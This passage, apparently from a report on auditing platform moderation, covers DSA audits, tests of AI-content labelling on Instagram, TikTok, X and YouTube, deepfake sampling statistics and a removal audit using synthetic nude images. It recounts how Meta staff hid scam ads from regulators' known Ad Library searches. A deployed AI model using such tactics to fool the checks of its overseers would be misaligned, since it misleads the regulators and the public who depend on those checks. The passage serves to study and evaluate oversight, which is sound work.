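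Auditors who examined the published figures found problems that outsiders could only suspect. Some transparency reports didn't match the platform's internal data. Weak monitoring had left the EU database with duplicate and missing records, which may explain part of what Trujillo and colleagues found. Some platforms had left out accuracy figures altogether.

The many negative opinions suggest that auditors aren't uniformly lenient towards the companies that pay them, though they can't show how thorough the audits were. Method is a bigger problem. An auditor can test controls, by checking that the platform has a procedure and follows it, or test outcomes, by judging a sample of decisions. Testing controls alone can miss a failure, because a platform can follow a sound procedure for reviewing flagged images while its classifier flags hardly any. KPMG found that only some auditors listed the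 approach they took to each duty. Sekwenz and colleagues say that EY, in its audit of Instagram, did not fully reconcile the transparency reports with the database. They want auditors to disclose their data, the period covered and how they chose their samples.

Auditors themselves complain that the law gives them little to measure against. KPMG attributes the many "positive with comments" verdicts on risk to Articles 34 and 35 being open to broad and subjective reading, and says more guidance is needed. Auditors have also dealt with open investigations in different ways. X received no negative verdict on any single duty, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the Commission's investigations. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because of similar investigations. The audits therefore tend to be least conclusive about the services that most concern the regulator.

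### When platforms know where outsiders will look

A check also loses its value if the platform can prepare for it. In 2024, scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including celebrity endorsements made with AI, alarmed Japanese regulators. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser. A Reuters investigation based on internal documents, republished by Carrier Management (2025), describes Meta's response.

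Anyone can search the ads on Meta's services through its public Ad Library. Meta's staff realised that the regulators were using keyword searches there as a simple test of how well the company dealt with scams. They worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. The stated aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months, staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan didn't introduce the verification rule. Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States, Europe and India.

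Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the company deleted the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He argued that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform.

He is right that each deletion removed a real scam. But suppose there are 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' favourite searches bring up 1,000 of them. If Meta deletes those 1,000, the regulators will find none, even though 9,000 remain. The searches gave a rough idea of the total number of scam ads before the clean-up, but afterwards they mainly measured how well Meta had guessed the search terms. Regulators could protect the test by keeping their search terms secret and changing them often, or better, by drawing a random sample of all ads.

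The wording of a platform's rules can have a similar effect on its figures. In the Reuters story reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes, police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its policies. The others, according to an internal presentation, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". If Meta measured precision, recall or prevalence against those policies, it would count the others as legitimate content. Staff also found $250,000 worth of crypto scam ads from an account posing as Canada's prime minister, and noted that current policies would not flag the account. Stone said that Meta had removed the ads for other reasons.

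Meta's evidence of progress included a 58% fall in user reports of scam ads over 18 months. There may well have been fewer scams, but people whose earlier reports led to no action may also have stopped reporting.

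## Do platforms label AI content that carries a readable mark?

In a controlled upload, researchers make files with AI tools, post them from their own accounts and record whether the platform adds an AI label. This test doesn't depend on the platform's own records. The researchers know that every file is synthetic, so each missing label is a miss. The share of files that get a label is the platform's recall on that set.

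A harmless street scene is enough for the test, so repeating it is safe and takes little effort. It is also about the easiest test of a labelling system, because the platform only has to read the file's mark and show a label.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must also visibly disclose that the content is artificial. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, point out that the disclosure duty exempts anyone acting in a purely personal capacity, which could cover a large share of social media users.

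These duties apply to whoever makes the content. The DSA's rules on reducing risk cover what a platform does with a mark. Rijsbosch and colleagues read the DSA's mention of deepfake markings as a clear expectation but not a direct obligation. A missing label in a test therefore doesn't by itself show that a platform broke the law.

### The tests so far

Indicator published the first large test in October 2025. Over three weeks, Alexios Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings and said that labelling was a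 work in progress.

The same month, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested eight platforms with a single video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Reporters first checked that the video's metadata identified it as AI-generated. Only YouTube labelled it, with an "Altered or synthetic content" notice inside the description, where viewers had to click to see it. One video can't establish any platform's labelling rate, since a platform that missed this one might have labelled others.

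Mantzarlis repeated the test for Indicator in March 2026, with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14%, and was the only platform that hadn't improved since October.

LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored 67% because each could read the marks of only two of the three companies, Google, OpenAI and Meta. Google and OpenAI record the AI origin in a C2PA manifest, while Meta records it in ordinary photo metadata, in a field defined by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), an industry standards body. According to IPTC, LinkedIn recognised all the content from Google and OpenAI but none from Meta. Pinterest could read Meta's field and OpenAI's manifest, but not Google's more complex manifest. Instagram seemed to read the photo field but not C2PA,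 which would explain most of its misses.

These scores depend heavily on which tools the tester used. If the tester had used only OpenAI files, LinkedIn and Pinterest would both have scored 100%, but with only Meta files, LinkedIn would have scored zero. A platform's labelling rate is an average over tools, weighted by the number of files the tester made with each. Outsiders don't know what weights would match the AI content that people upload.

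Rijsbosch and colleagues used fewer files but more tools. On 21 September 2026, they asked ten generators for a photorealistic image and a photorealistic video of a person walking down a street. Some tools could make only one of the two, so this produced 17 files. They checked each file with a metadata viewer and with the checkers for C2PA, OpenAI and SynthID marks. Fifteen files had a machine-readable mark, and the two from Luma had only a visible watermark. The researchers then posted the files from an empty account and checked for an automatic label after 24 hours. YouTube accepted only the eight videos, so there were 59 uploads.

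The platforms labelled 36 of the 59, or 61%. The last two columns of the table separate the files with a valid C2PA manifest from the rest. They are calculated from the paper's results for each file.

| Platform | Uploads labelled | Share | With valid C2PA | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% | 11 of 11 | 3 of 6 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% | 7 of 11 | 3 of 6 |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% | 7 of 11 | 0 of 6 |
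| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Total | 36 of 59 | 61% | 28 of 38 | 8 of 21 |

Instagram labelled every file with a valid C2PA manifest, including those from Google and OpenAI. It probably started reading C2PA after March, so much of its rise from 14% to 82% is likely to be a real improvement, even though the two tests used different mixes of tools. X has changed too. A UK parliamentary briefing from January 2026, cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues, reported that X had no specific labelling measures for AI apart from Community Notes, which are corrections written by users.

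The platforms' stated methods didn't predict very well which files they would label. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it missed both OpenAI files and the images from Adobe and Runway. YouTube also says it reads this metadata, but it missed the videos from Grok and OpenAI. X doesn't name any method. It labelled everything from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway and nothing from the other six tools.

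Instagram labelled Luma's image and YouTube labelled Luma's video, but neither label can have come from a machine-readable mark. The platforms may have detected the visible watermark or used a classifier. In May 2026, YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* announced automatic detection for realistic AI videos that creators hadn't disclosed.

A label also has to be somewhere people will see it. Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. Seven of the 36 labels, all on those two platforms, were probably of this kind, because they have a different symbol in the paper's results. Leaving them out would lower the total to 29 of 59, or 49%, and Instagram's score to 8 of 17.

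A platform may read the mark even if it shows no label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. For example, a platform might recognise a file as synthetic and show it to fewer people without telling anyone. Controlled uploads measure only what viewers are told, so the platform may detect more AI content than they show.

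### What happens to the marks after upload

Before deleting their posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded what they could and checked the files again for marks. TikTok allowed downloads of everything, Instagram only of videos, and X only of images. The researchers retrieved the YouTube videos through the uploader's account. Most of the original marks were gone, and those that remained were ones that OpenAI's and Google's checkers can detect. The Washington Post found the same loss of metadata on all eight platforms it tested.

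Only four of the 15 marked files had a SynthID watermark in the picture itself: both Gemini files, OpenAI's image and Runway's image. The other 11 appear to have relied on metadata, so a copy downloaded from a platform would often have lost its original mark.

Suppose somebody posts a video whose only mark is metadata, and Instagram reads the mark and labels the video. Another user downloads the video and posts it on X. If Instagram removed the metadata, X has no mark to read and its users see no label, even though neither person tried to hide anything. Journalists who download the video to check where it came from won't find the mark either.

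TikTok is a partial exception because when it labels a post, it consistently adds its own mark, both in the metadata and as a C2PA credential, so a downloaded copy still carries a sign of AI origin. Some files downloaded from YouTube also had C2PA signals. The other platforms could presumably do what TikTok does. EU guidelines on elections recommend that labels stay on content when people share it, but Sekwenz describes this as applying to shares on the same platform, which leaves out the copy on X.

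Tests that use only fresh files don't show how often platforms label copies downloaded from other platforms. Researchers could measure this by posting each file on one platform, downloading it, posting the copy on another, and reporting separate labelling rates for originals and copies.

### How far 36 of 59 can be generalised

If the 59 uploads were independent draws from a large pool of similar AI content, the true labelling rate would probably be between about 48% and 72%. This is the 95% Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples than adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors:

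(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 36/59, n is 59 and z is 1.96. The ranges for single platforms are much wider: 59–94% for Instagram, 36–78% for TikTok, 22–64% for X and 31–86% for YouTube.

The 59 uploads weren't independent, because they came from only 17 files, each posted to three or four platforms. A platform that can't read a tool's marks will often miss both the tool's image and its video, so the second upload adds little information. Results also cluster by tool, with labels on all seven Gemini uploads but only one of seven from Kling. Treating the ten tools as the sample, instead of the 59 uploads, widens the overall range to roughly 40–82%.

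Even this wider range assumes that the ten tools are typical of what people use. Rijsbosch and colleagues chose widely used tools, but not at random. They also used a single account over a short period, which they acknowledge may have affected the results. If a platform treats new or empty accounts differently, every upload from that account has the same bias, and more uploads wouldn't remove it. One prompt also covers little of what people make, and Indicator found that the upload device mattered too. A better test of the same size would use several accounts, devices, days and prompts, and more tools with fewer files from each.

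Comparisons between platforms are more reliable than the rates themselves, because the platforms received the same files. Instagram labelled all seven files that X labelled and another seven that X missed. If the two were equally good, a split of seven to none would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The seven files that only Instagram labelled came from five tools, and counting each tool once raises that chance to about 6%. Instagram was probably better than X at labelling this kind of file in September, but the gap between TikTok's 59% and YouTube's 63% is weak evidence of a real difference.

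### Why marked files are the easy case

Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable marks, and the researchers had no reason to hide where the files came from. Scammers do, and they can choose a generator that adds no mark, or remove the mark before posting. *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes marking by deployed models as limited but growing, and most common for images. The results of controlled uploads are therefore likely to overstate how well platforms perform against people who set out to deceive.

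How much they flatter it depends on how many deceptive files still have a readable mark. With m for that share, L₁ for the labelling rate on marked files and L₀ for the rate on unmarked ones:

overall labelling rate = mL₁ + (1 − m)L₀

Excluding Luma's files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 marked uploads, so L₁ was about 65%. As a hypothetical example, if 20% of deceptive videos kept their marks and platforms labelled 10% of the rest, the overall labelling rate would be 21%. The test provides almost no evidence about L₀. The platforms labelled two of the seven Luma uploads, but those had a visible watermark, which a deceptive file may lack. In the same paper's sample of posts already in circulation, only a third of the deepfakes found through searches on sensitive topics had a platform label.

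The test could also underestimate how often platforms catch popular fakes. The posts came from an empty account and stayed up for only a day, so few people would have seen them. Platforms may save slower or more expensive checks for posts that spread widely or that users report, and the test posts would not have triggered those checks.

### Labels on real photographs

All the test files were synthetic, so a platform that put an AI label on every post would have scored 100%. To find out how often a platform wrongly labels genuine material, researchers also need to upload authentic control files, such as photographs they took themselves.

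The control files should include the kinds of photograph that platforms are most likely to mislabel as AI-generated. Some should come straight from a camera, and others should have had light retouching with AI tools. Some should carry a C2PA manifest from the camera, because a platform that treated every manifest as a sign of AI would label them wrongly. To show that the false label rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 photographs with no false labels.

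Labels that rely on readable marks can also appear on real photographs that have been retouched. In 2024, photographers complained that their real photographs were getting the "Made with AI" label, which Meta had begun adding to images that carried industry-standard signals. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reports that the photography site PetaPixel triggered the label in tests by using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck". Meta acknowledged that minor retouching had set off the label and changed the wording to "AI info".

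In these cases, Meta's system had correctly read the marks, which recorded that somebody had used an AI tool, but the label wrongly told viewers that the whole picture was made with AI. Whether a label is false therefore depends partly on its wording. On a retouched photograph, "Made with AI" is misleading, while "AI info" is vague but defensible. Anyone running a test with control files would have to decide which wordings count as false before counting errors.

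The problem hasn't gone away entirely. Meta's help page still says that using an AI editing tool to change a picture's size or colour may leave a signal that Meta's systems read when deciding whether to label the picture. The guidelines announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) make an exception for standard editing, which, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues, includes colour adjustments and rescaling. Sekwenz notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice encouraged generators to record in the mark what kind of change they had made, which would let a platform distinguish a resized photograph from an AI-generated image.

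Creators can't always correct a false AI label. When Gao and colleagues reviewed platform policies in 2025, TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube all stressed that users couldn't remove AI labels themselves. YouTube now lets creators correct a label that its own detection system added. They still can't remove one if the file's C2PA metadata marks it as fully AI-generated, or if they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools. YouTube treats a mark as much stronger evidence than its detection system's result, which is reasonable as long as the mark is accurate.

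Wrongly identifying a photograph as AI-generated has recently become more harmful to the photographer. On 2 December 2026, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI posts without a label. It conceded that its systems "may not always get this right" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). The policy also covers Facebook, and accounts that repeatedly post unlabelled AI content will no longer be recommended (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*).

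Testers can record more under the new rules. *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026) describes notices that creators see before publication if their file contains signals of AI use. A tester who sees this notice knows that Instagram read the mark, even if no label follows. Testers could also record whether Instagram limits the reach of their unlabelled posts, and whether it does the same to genuine photographs.

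Instagram's own count of mistakes may be unreliable. A photographer whose real picture loses reach can ask for a review or declare that the picture was made with AI, and some will choose the declaration because it is quicker. Instagram would then count the post as properly disclosed AI content, and viewers would see an AI label on a real photograph. Researchers who upload their own photographs would know that the label was wrong.

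## How much do platforms miss among posts people see?

Controlled uploads show how a platform treats files that testers made, nearly all of which carried a readable mark. To learn how it treats fakes that other people post, researchers can collect posts from the platform, have people judge which are AI-generated, and check which of those have an AI label. The judges have to rely on how a post looks, so the method's accuracy depends on how well they can spot fakes.

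### A sample of 500 posts

Rijsbosch and colleagues did this alongside their upload test. At the end of August 2026, they searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from fresh accounts, using the same 20 keywords on each. Fifteen were meant to find posts on sensitive subjects, such as "war", "police", "migrants" and "trump". The other five referred to AI, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". The official research interfaces leave out AI labels, so the researchers scraped the posts instead, taking 150 per keyword from each platform. They then removed duplicates, posts from before late August 2023 and posts with several images or videos, which left 10,722 posts.

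The researchers then drew a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform. For each platform, 100 posts came from the risk-related keywords and 25 from the AI keywords. Three of the researchers coded the sample. They first decided whether the picture or video was generated or substantially altered with AI, using a strict standard that required clear signs such as impossible physics or garbled lettering. If it was, they decided whether it met the EU's definition of a deepfake by imagining a viewer with little digital experience who watches once at normal speed, which made it easier for a post to qualify.

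They judged 177 posts to be generated or altered, including 75 deepfakes. The risk-related keywords had turned up 43 of the deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had an AI label. This count includes labels that creators added with the platform's tool, so the share that platforms detected themselves may be lower. On Instagram and TikTok, which record the source of a label, creators had added roughly 40% of the labels in the full collection.

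With only 43 deepfakes, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 20% to 47%. The rates for individual platforms were between 20% and 50%, but there were too few posts per platform to rank them.

The coders' judgements add further uncertainty. All three coded the first 50 posts, and pairs coded the rest independently. The pairs agreed 83% of the time on whether a post was generated or altered. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

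κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Here it was 0.68, which is respectable for such a hard task, but it still means the pairs disagreed on roughly 75 posts and settled them by discussion. The labelling rate would have been 29% if they had counted five more unlabelled posts as deepfakes, and 37% if they had counted five fewer.

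The 59 deepfakes with known view counts had a median of 160,000 views, so the typical one was widely seen. The mean was 8 million, which shows that a few very popular posts account for most of the views. The share of *views* that came with a label could therefore be very different from 33%, depending on whether those few posts had labels.

Estimating what share of deepfakes platforms label requires checking which posts the labels are on, not just counting labels in the full collection. About 9% of the posts found through risk-related keywords had an AI label, and about 11% of the coded ones were deepfakes. Comparing those two figures would suggest that platforms label most deepfakes, but only 14 of the 400 coded posts (3.5%) were labelled deepfakes. Many of the other labels were probably on AI content that nobody would mistake for real, such as cartoons.

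Posts found through the AI keywords had labels much more often. A creator who writes "madewithai" in the caption has little to hide and is probably more willing to switch on the label. The coders also found a watermark or line of text disclosing the picture's origin within the picture itself on 31 of the 141 posts that were AI-generated or 3D-rendered. But 14 of those 31 had only Gemini's small symbol in a corner, and 25 of the 31 already had a label or mentioned AI in the caption.

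### Why other samples give other rates

Fact-checkers coordinated by the non-profit Science Feedback found a lower rate in *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). Of the posts they judged false or misleading that contained AI-generated images or video, only 16.5% had a visible label from either the platform or the creator. The fact-checkers collected 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine, then drew 500 for each of six platforms in each of four countries. They weighted the sample by views, so the results approximate what people saw.

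The report also lists labelling rates for each platform: 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook, 0.9% for YouTube and zero elsewhere. That can't be right, because the overall rate of 16.5% would then be higher than the rate on any platform. The figures add up to almost exactly 16.5%, so they are probably each platform's labelled posts as a share of the posts on all platforms. They would fit 36 labelled posts out of 218, with 30 on TikTok, four on Facebook and two on YouTube. From the report's other figures, TikTok's own rate would then be roughly a quarter. TikTok also accounted for 69% of the 34 million views of AI-generated misinformation in the sample, according to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*.

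*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, an AI Forensics study by Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), found a higher labelling rate on TikTok. It examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of TikTok's results contained AI imagery, and about half of those had a label. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this half includes posts whose only disclosure was an AI hashtag in the caption. On Instagram the labelling rate was 23%, but that was three posts out of 13, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 8% to 50%. The device also mattered, because Instagram's website didn't show AI labels in 2025, though it did by August 2026.

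A follow-up, AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat*, covered 354 TikTok accounts that specialised in AI content and had posted over 43,000 times in a month. Creators had disclosed much of this content, but 55% of it had no label, and TikTok itself had labelled less than 1.38%.

Kuipers (2025) studied videos with AI-related hashtags for a TU Delft master's thesis, *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*. Labels appeared on 51.9% of 6,039 YouTube Shorts and 36.9% of 6,276 TikTok videos. TikTok itself had labeled only 1.5% of the TikTok videos. Kuipers then coded 308 videos from each platform for whether the platform's own rules required a label.

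| | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a label and had one | 151 | 49 |
| Needed a label but had none | 74 | 29 |
| Had a label but didn't need one | 3 | 105 |
| Neither needed nor had one | 80 | 125 |

These counts give a recall of 67% for TikTok and 63% for YouTube. However, Kuipers had deliberately chosen equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled videos, and labelled ones were less common than that on TikTok. With s for the share of all videos that had a label, a for the share of labelled videos that needed one, and b for the share of unlabelled videos that needed one, the corrected figure is:

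recall = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

For TikTok, s is 0.369, a is 151/154 and b is 74/154, so recall falls to 54%. For YouTube, recall rises slightly, to 65%. The correction reverses the order of the two platforms. TikTok's own labels, without those from creators, covered only about 2% of the videos that needed one.

| Sample | What the coders looked for | Share with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Kuipers, March 2025 | Videos with AI hashtags that needed a label | TikTok 54%, YouTube 65% (corrected) |
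| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | Any AI imagery in top search results | TikTok about half, Instagram 23% |
| AI Forensics, 2025 | Posts by accounts specialising in AI content | TikTok about 45% |
| Science Feedback, October 2025 | AI-generated misinformation, weighted by views | 16.5% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | Deepfakes found through risk-related keywords | 33% |

The samples differ too much for the table to show a trend, although labelling rates fall and then partly recover from top to bottom. Kuipers and AI Forensics included openly artificial posts, while Science Feedback and Rijsbosch and colleagues counted only posts that were misleading or could deceive. People who want to deceive have a reason not to add a label, so labelling rates should be lower among such posts even if the platforms' tools are the same.

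The figures also combine what creators disclose with what platforms detect. Creators had added 96% of TikTok's labels in Kuipers' sample, but 37% in the 2026 collection by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The samples aren't identical, but such a large shift suggests that TikTok now detects much more by itself, an improvement that total labelling rates wouldn't show.

Work on X's Community Notes is sometimes cited alongside these audits, but it measures how often people mention AI. Chrysidis and colleagues searched the text of about 152,000 pairs of posts and the notes that users had proposed for them, and didn't record X's AI labels. About 11% of the notes mentioned AI, compared with less than 1% of the posts. Only about 14% of the posts contained AI-generated media, so if every mention of AI in a post was a disclosure, up to 7% of the posts with such media disclosed it.

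The notes are still another useful way to find fakes, but a sample built from them is biased because it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed or cared enough to write a note about. For AI-generated videos, the first note arrived after a median of 11.3 hours, about two hours later than for real footage with a false caption.

### Labels on the wrong posts

Coding real posts can reveal wrong labels as well as missing ones. Pandemic warning labels show how large the problem of wrong labels can get. In 2021, Ling, Gummadi and Zannettou (2022), in *Learn the Facts About COVID-19*, collected about 41,000 TikTok videos with pandemic-related hashtags and found warning labels on 46% of them. TikTok seemed to assign labels by hashtag, since they appeared on 99% of videos tagged #coronavirus but only 10% of those tagged #mask.

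They then coded 222 videos that really were about COVID-19. Of these, 37 contained misinformation or other harmful content, and TikTok had labeled 20 of them. It had also labeled 83 harmless videos, including one by the World Health Organization. Recall was therefore 54%, and precision was 19%.

The paper reports that, of all 222 videos, 37.3% were wrongly labelled and 7.7% were wrongly left unlabelled. Sekwenz repeats both figures in a discussion of AI labels. TikTok missed 17 of the 37 harmful videos, a miss rate of 46%. A reader could easily mistake the 7.7% for this rate, because it counts the same 17 videos as a share of all 222.

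The 83 are mistakes only if the label was a warning. "Learn the facts about COVID-19" also works as a link to information, which TikTok may have wanted on every video about the subject. The same sample included 143 English-language videos that had nothing to do with COVID-19, and 33 of them had a label, which this explanation doesn't account for. Sekwenz also cites research that found wrong and missing warning labels on Twitter, with inconsistencies between languages and formats.

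AI labels raise the same difficulty about what counts as an error. In Kuipers' sample, 105 of YouTube's labels were unneeded, which gives a precision of 32%. Nearly all of them were on clearly unrealistic videos, which YouTube's rules exempt and TikTok's don't. A viewer who read "altered or synthetic content" under a video of a flying dog was not misled. The rules also affect the number of misses. About 85% of the 74 TikTok videos that lacked a required label were clearly unrealistic, which leaves around 11 that showed real people, altered real events or realistic scenes.

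Labels on genuine footage would be more serious, but they seem to be rare. Only five of the 323 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues did not judge to be generated or altered had an AI label, so at most about 1.5% were wrongly labelled. The coders had spent a long time on these five posts without finding clear enough signs of AI, so they probably missed some fakes that had been labelled correctly.

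### Is the measured miss rate too high or too low?

Those five posts show why researchers can't simply treat coders' judgments as correct. The measured miss rate will be too high if coders overlook fakes that the platform labelled, and too low if they overlook fakes that the platform also missed. Rijsbosch and colleagues say their counts are probably a lower bound and that they may have missed the most sophisticated deepfakes. That lower bound applies to the number of deepfakes, but the share without a label could be too high or too low. Coders can also mistake a real video for a fake and wrongly count it as a miss.

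This method can't count posts that the platform has already removed. Suppose people upload 100 deepfakes, and the platform removes 40 within hours and labels 20 of the remaining 60. Researchers who search a week later find 60 deepfakes, 20 of them labelled, and report that the platform missed two thirds, although it acted on 60 of the original 100. Limiting a post's reach has a similar effect, because a post that the platform no longer recommends is less likely to turn up in a search.

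How much this matters depends on the type of abuse. For harmless-looking political fakes, which platforms mostly leave up, the sample probably includes most of what was posted. For sexual deepfakes, which most platforms ban, it includes mainly those the platforms failed to remove. When Rijsbosch and colleagues checked again two to four weeks later, only four of the 75 deepfakes were gone, three from TikTok and one from Instagram, and two of the four had carried a label. They couldn't tell how many others had disappeared before the first search. All four age-restricted deepfakes they found on X were sexual, so some sexual deepfakes do stay up, at least on X.

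### Estimating the fakes that nobody found

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. This is called capture-recapture. With n₁ and n₂ for the number found in each search and m for the number found in both, the estimated total is:

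N = n₁ × n₂ / m

For deepfakes, the coders' review can serve as one search and the platform's labels as the other. Suppose the coders find 60 deepfakes in a set of posts, the platform labels 40, and 24 are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 24, or 100. Together the two searches found 76, so about 24 are on neither list.

The sample of 500 posts allows a rough version of this. Suppose, for illustration, that all five labelled posts the coders had not recognised were deepfakes found through the risk-related keywords. In that case, the coders found 43 deepfakes, the platforms labelled 19, and 14 were on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 58, including ten that neither the coders nor the platforms had identified. The platforms' recall would be 19 out of 58, or 33%.

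That is the same as the original 14 out of 43, and always will be, because dividing n₂ by N gives m/n₁, the share of the coders' finds that had a label. Capture-recapture can estimate how many fakes escaped both searches, but it can't correct the labelling rate. Both the estimate and the rate depend on the assumption that fakes are equally likely to have a label whether or not the coders can spot them.

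This assumption fails if both searches find the same obvious cases. Suppose there are 200 deepfakes, 100 crude and 100 convincing. The coders spot 90 of the crude ones and ten of the convincing ones. The platform labels 50 of the crude ones and ten of the convincing ones. If their finds overlap only by chance within each group, 45 crude fakes and one convincing fake are on both lists. The estimated total is 100 × 60 / 46, or about 130, which is 70 too few. The platform's recall appears to be 46% when it is actually 30%.

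Something like this probably happened in the real sample. The coders could use visible watermarks and captions as evidence, and a creator who mentions AI in the caption is also more likely to add a label. But the opposite can also happen, because the best generators may produce both the most convincing images and the most reliable invisible marks. Platforms would then catch the fakes that people miss, the overlap would be too small, and the formula would overestimate the number of fakes and underestimate recall. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

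Researchers could reduce the problem by hiding the captions from the coders and adding a third search that works differently, such as a watermark checker or Community Notes. With three lists, they can see whether two of them overlap more than expected. They could also mix files of known origin into the posts that the coders judge. If the coders spotted only 70 of 100 planted fakes, their 43 finds would suggest about 61 deepfakes. This works only if the planted fakes are as hard to spot as the ones in circulation, and it still leaves out everything the platform had already removed.

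## Do removal requests work, and how fast?

In a reporting audit, researchers report posts they already know about, then record whether and when the platform removes them. Because they have a complete list of what they reported, they can count both the posts that are removed and those that stay up.

### Fifty nude images of women who don't exist

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran such an audit on X for *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, about two years before US platforms faced a legal deadline for removing sexual deepfakes. They compared removal requests made under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity with copyright claims made under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which shields platforms from liability for their users' copyright infringement if they promptly remove what rights holders report.

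The researchers generated five realistic nude images, each of a different invented woman, and posted all five from each of ten new accounts, for a total of 50 posts. The posts had hashtags such as "#porn" and no other caption. After waiting at least ten days to give X time to act on its own, they reported each post separately, posing as the woman shown. For five of the accounts, they used the nudity form and wrote that the photo was of them and had been posted without their consent. For the other five, they used the copyright form and wrote that they owned the copyright.

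X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours (20.3 hours on average) and temporarily suspended the five accounts. Three weeks after the reports, all 25 images in the nudity group were still up, and X had not replied to those reports or penalised the accounts.

Both groups contained the same five pictures, posted from nearly identical accounts, so the type of request probably explains the difference. But the two types differed in several ways. The copyright notice included a legal statement, a street address and a link to the original picture. The nudity form required an official ID, according to the paper's comparison of the two forms, and an invented woman has no genuine one. If X discarded the nudity reports for that reason, a real victim might have done better. But X never asked for more information about those reports, although it did in a trial run when a copyright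 notice was too short. Copyright claims may also be easier to process, because the reviewer doesn't have to decide whether somebody consented.

*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Li's explanation: "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." Legal pressure is probably the main reason, but the audit can't separate the law's effect from the effects of other differences between the two forms.

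Even with 0 removals from 25 nudity reports, X's true removal rate for such reports could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence, if it decided each report independently. But X seems to work in batches, since copies of the same woman's picture disappeared within minutes of each other. If X made only five decisions on the 25 nudity reports, one for each woman, the upper limit rises to 45%. The difference between the copyright and nudity groups is much more certain. If X had cleared five of the ten accounts at random, it would have had a 1 in 252 chance of picking exactly the five in the copyright group.

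All the images showed young white women, and the posts averaged eight views in three weeks, so the result may not hold for other victims or for images that spread widely. The small audience was partly deliberate, since Li and colleagues did not promote the posts and chose X partly because it has no volunteer moderators who would have to look at the images. They also checked every face with facial recognition and reverse image search and kept only those that matched no real person. Their university's review board classified the study as "not regulated" because it involved no human subjects, which the researchers see as a sign of how little such boards can guide this kind of work. They acknowledge that image generators may have been trained on pictures of people who never agreed to it. They also used copyright notices for a purpose the law didn't intend, as they acknowledge, though 25 notices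 are few compared with the 150,000 or more that X receives in a year.

Victims have also described getting no response. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, in which over half of those who had reported intimate image abuse never heard back from the platform. About 41% had reported content more than three times. Refuge interviewed survivors of domestic abuse, who may not be typical of everyone who files a report, but their cases were real, unlike those in the audit.

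The audit describes X before the Take It Down Act, and it will be two years old when it appears in a conference journal's 2026 volume. Nobody seems to have published a repeat under the new law.

### Repeated tests of hate speech removal

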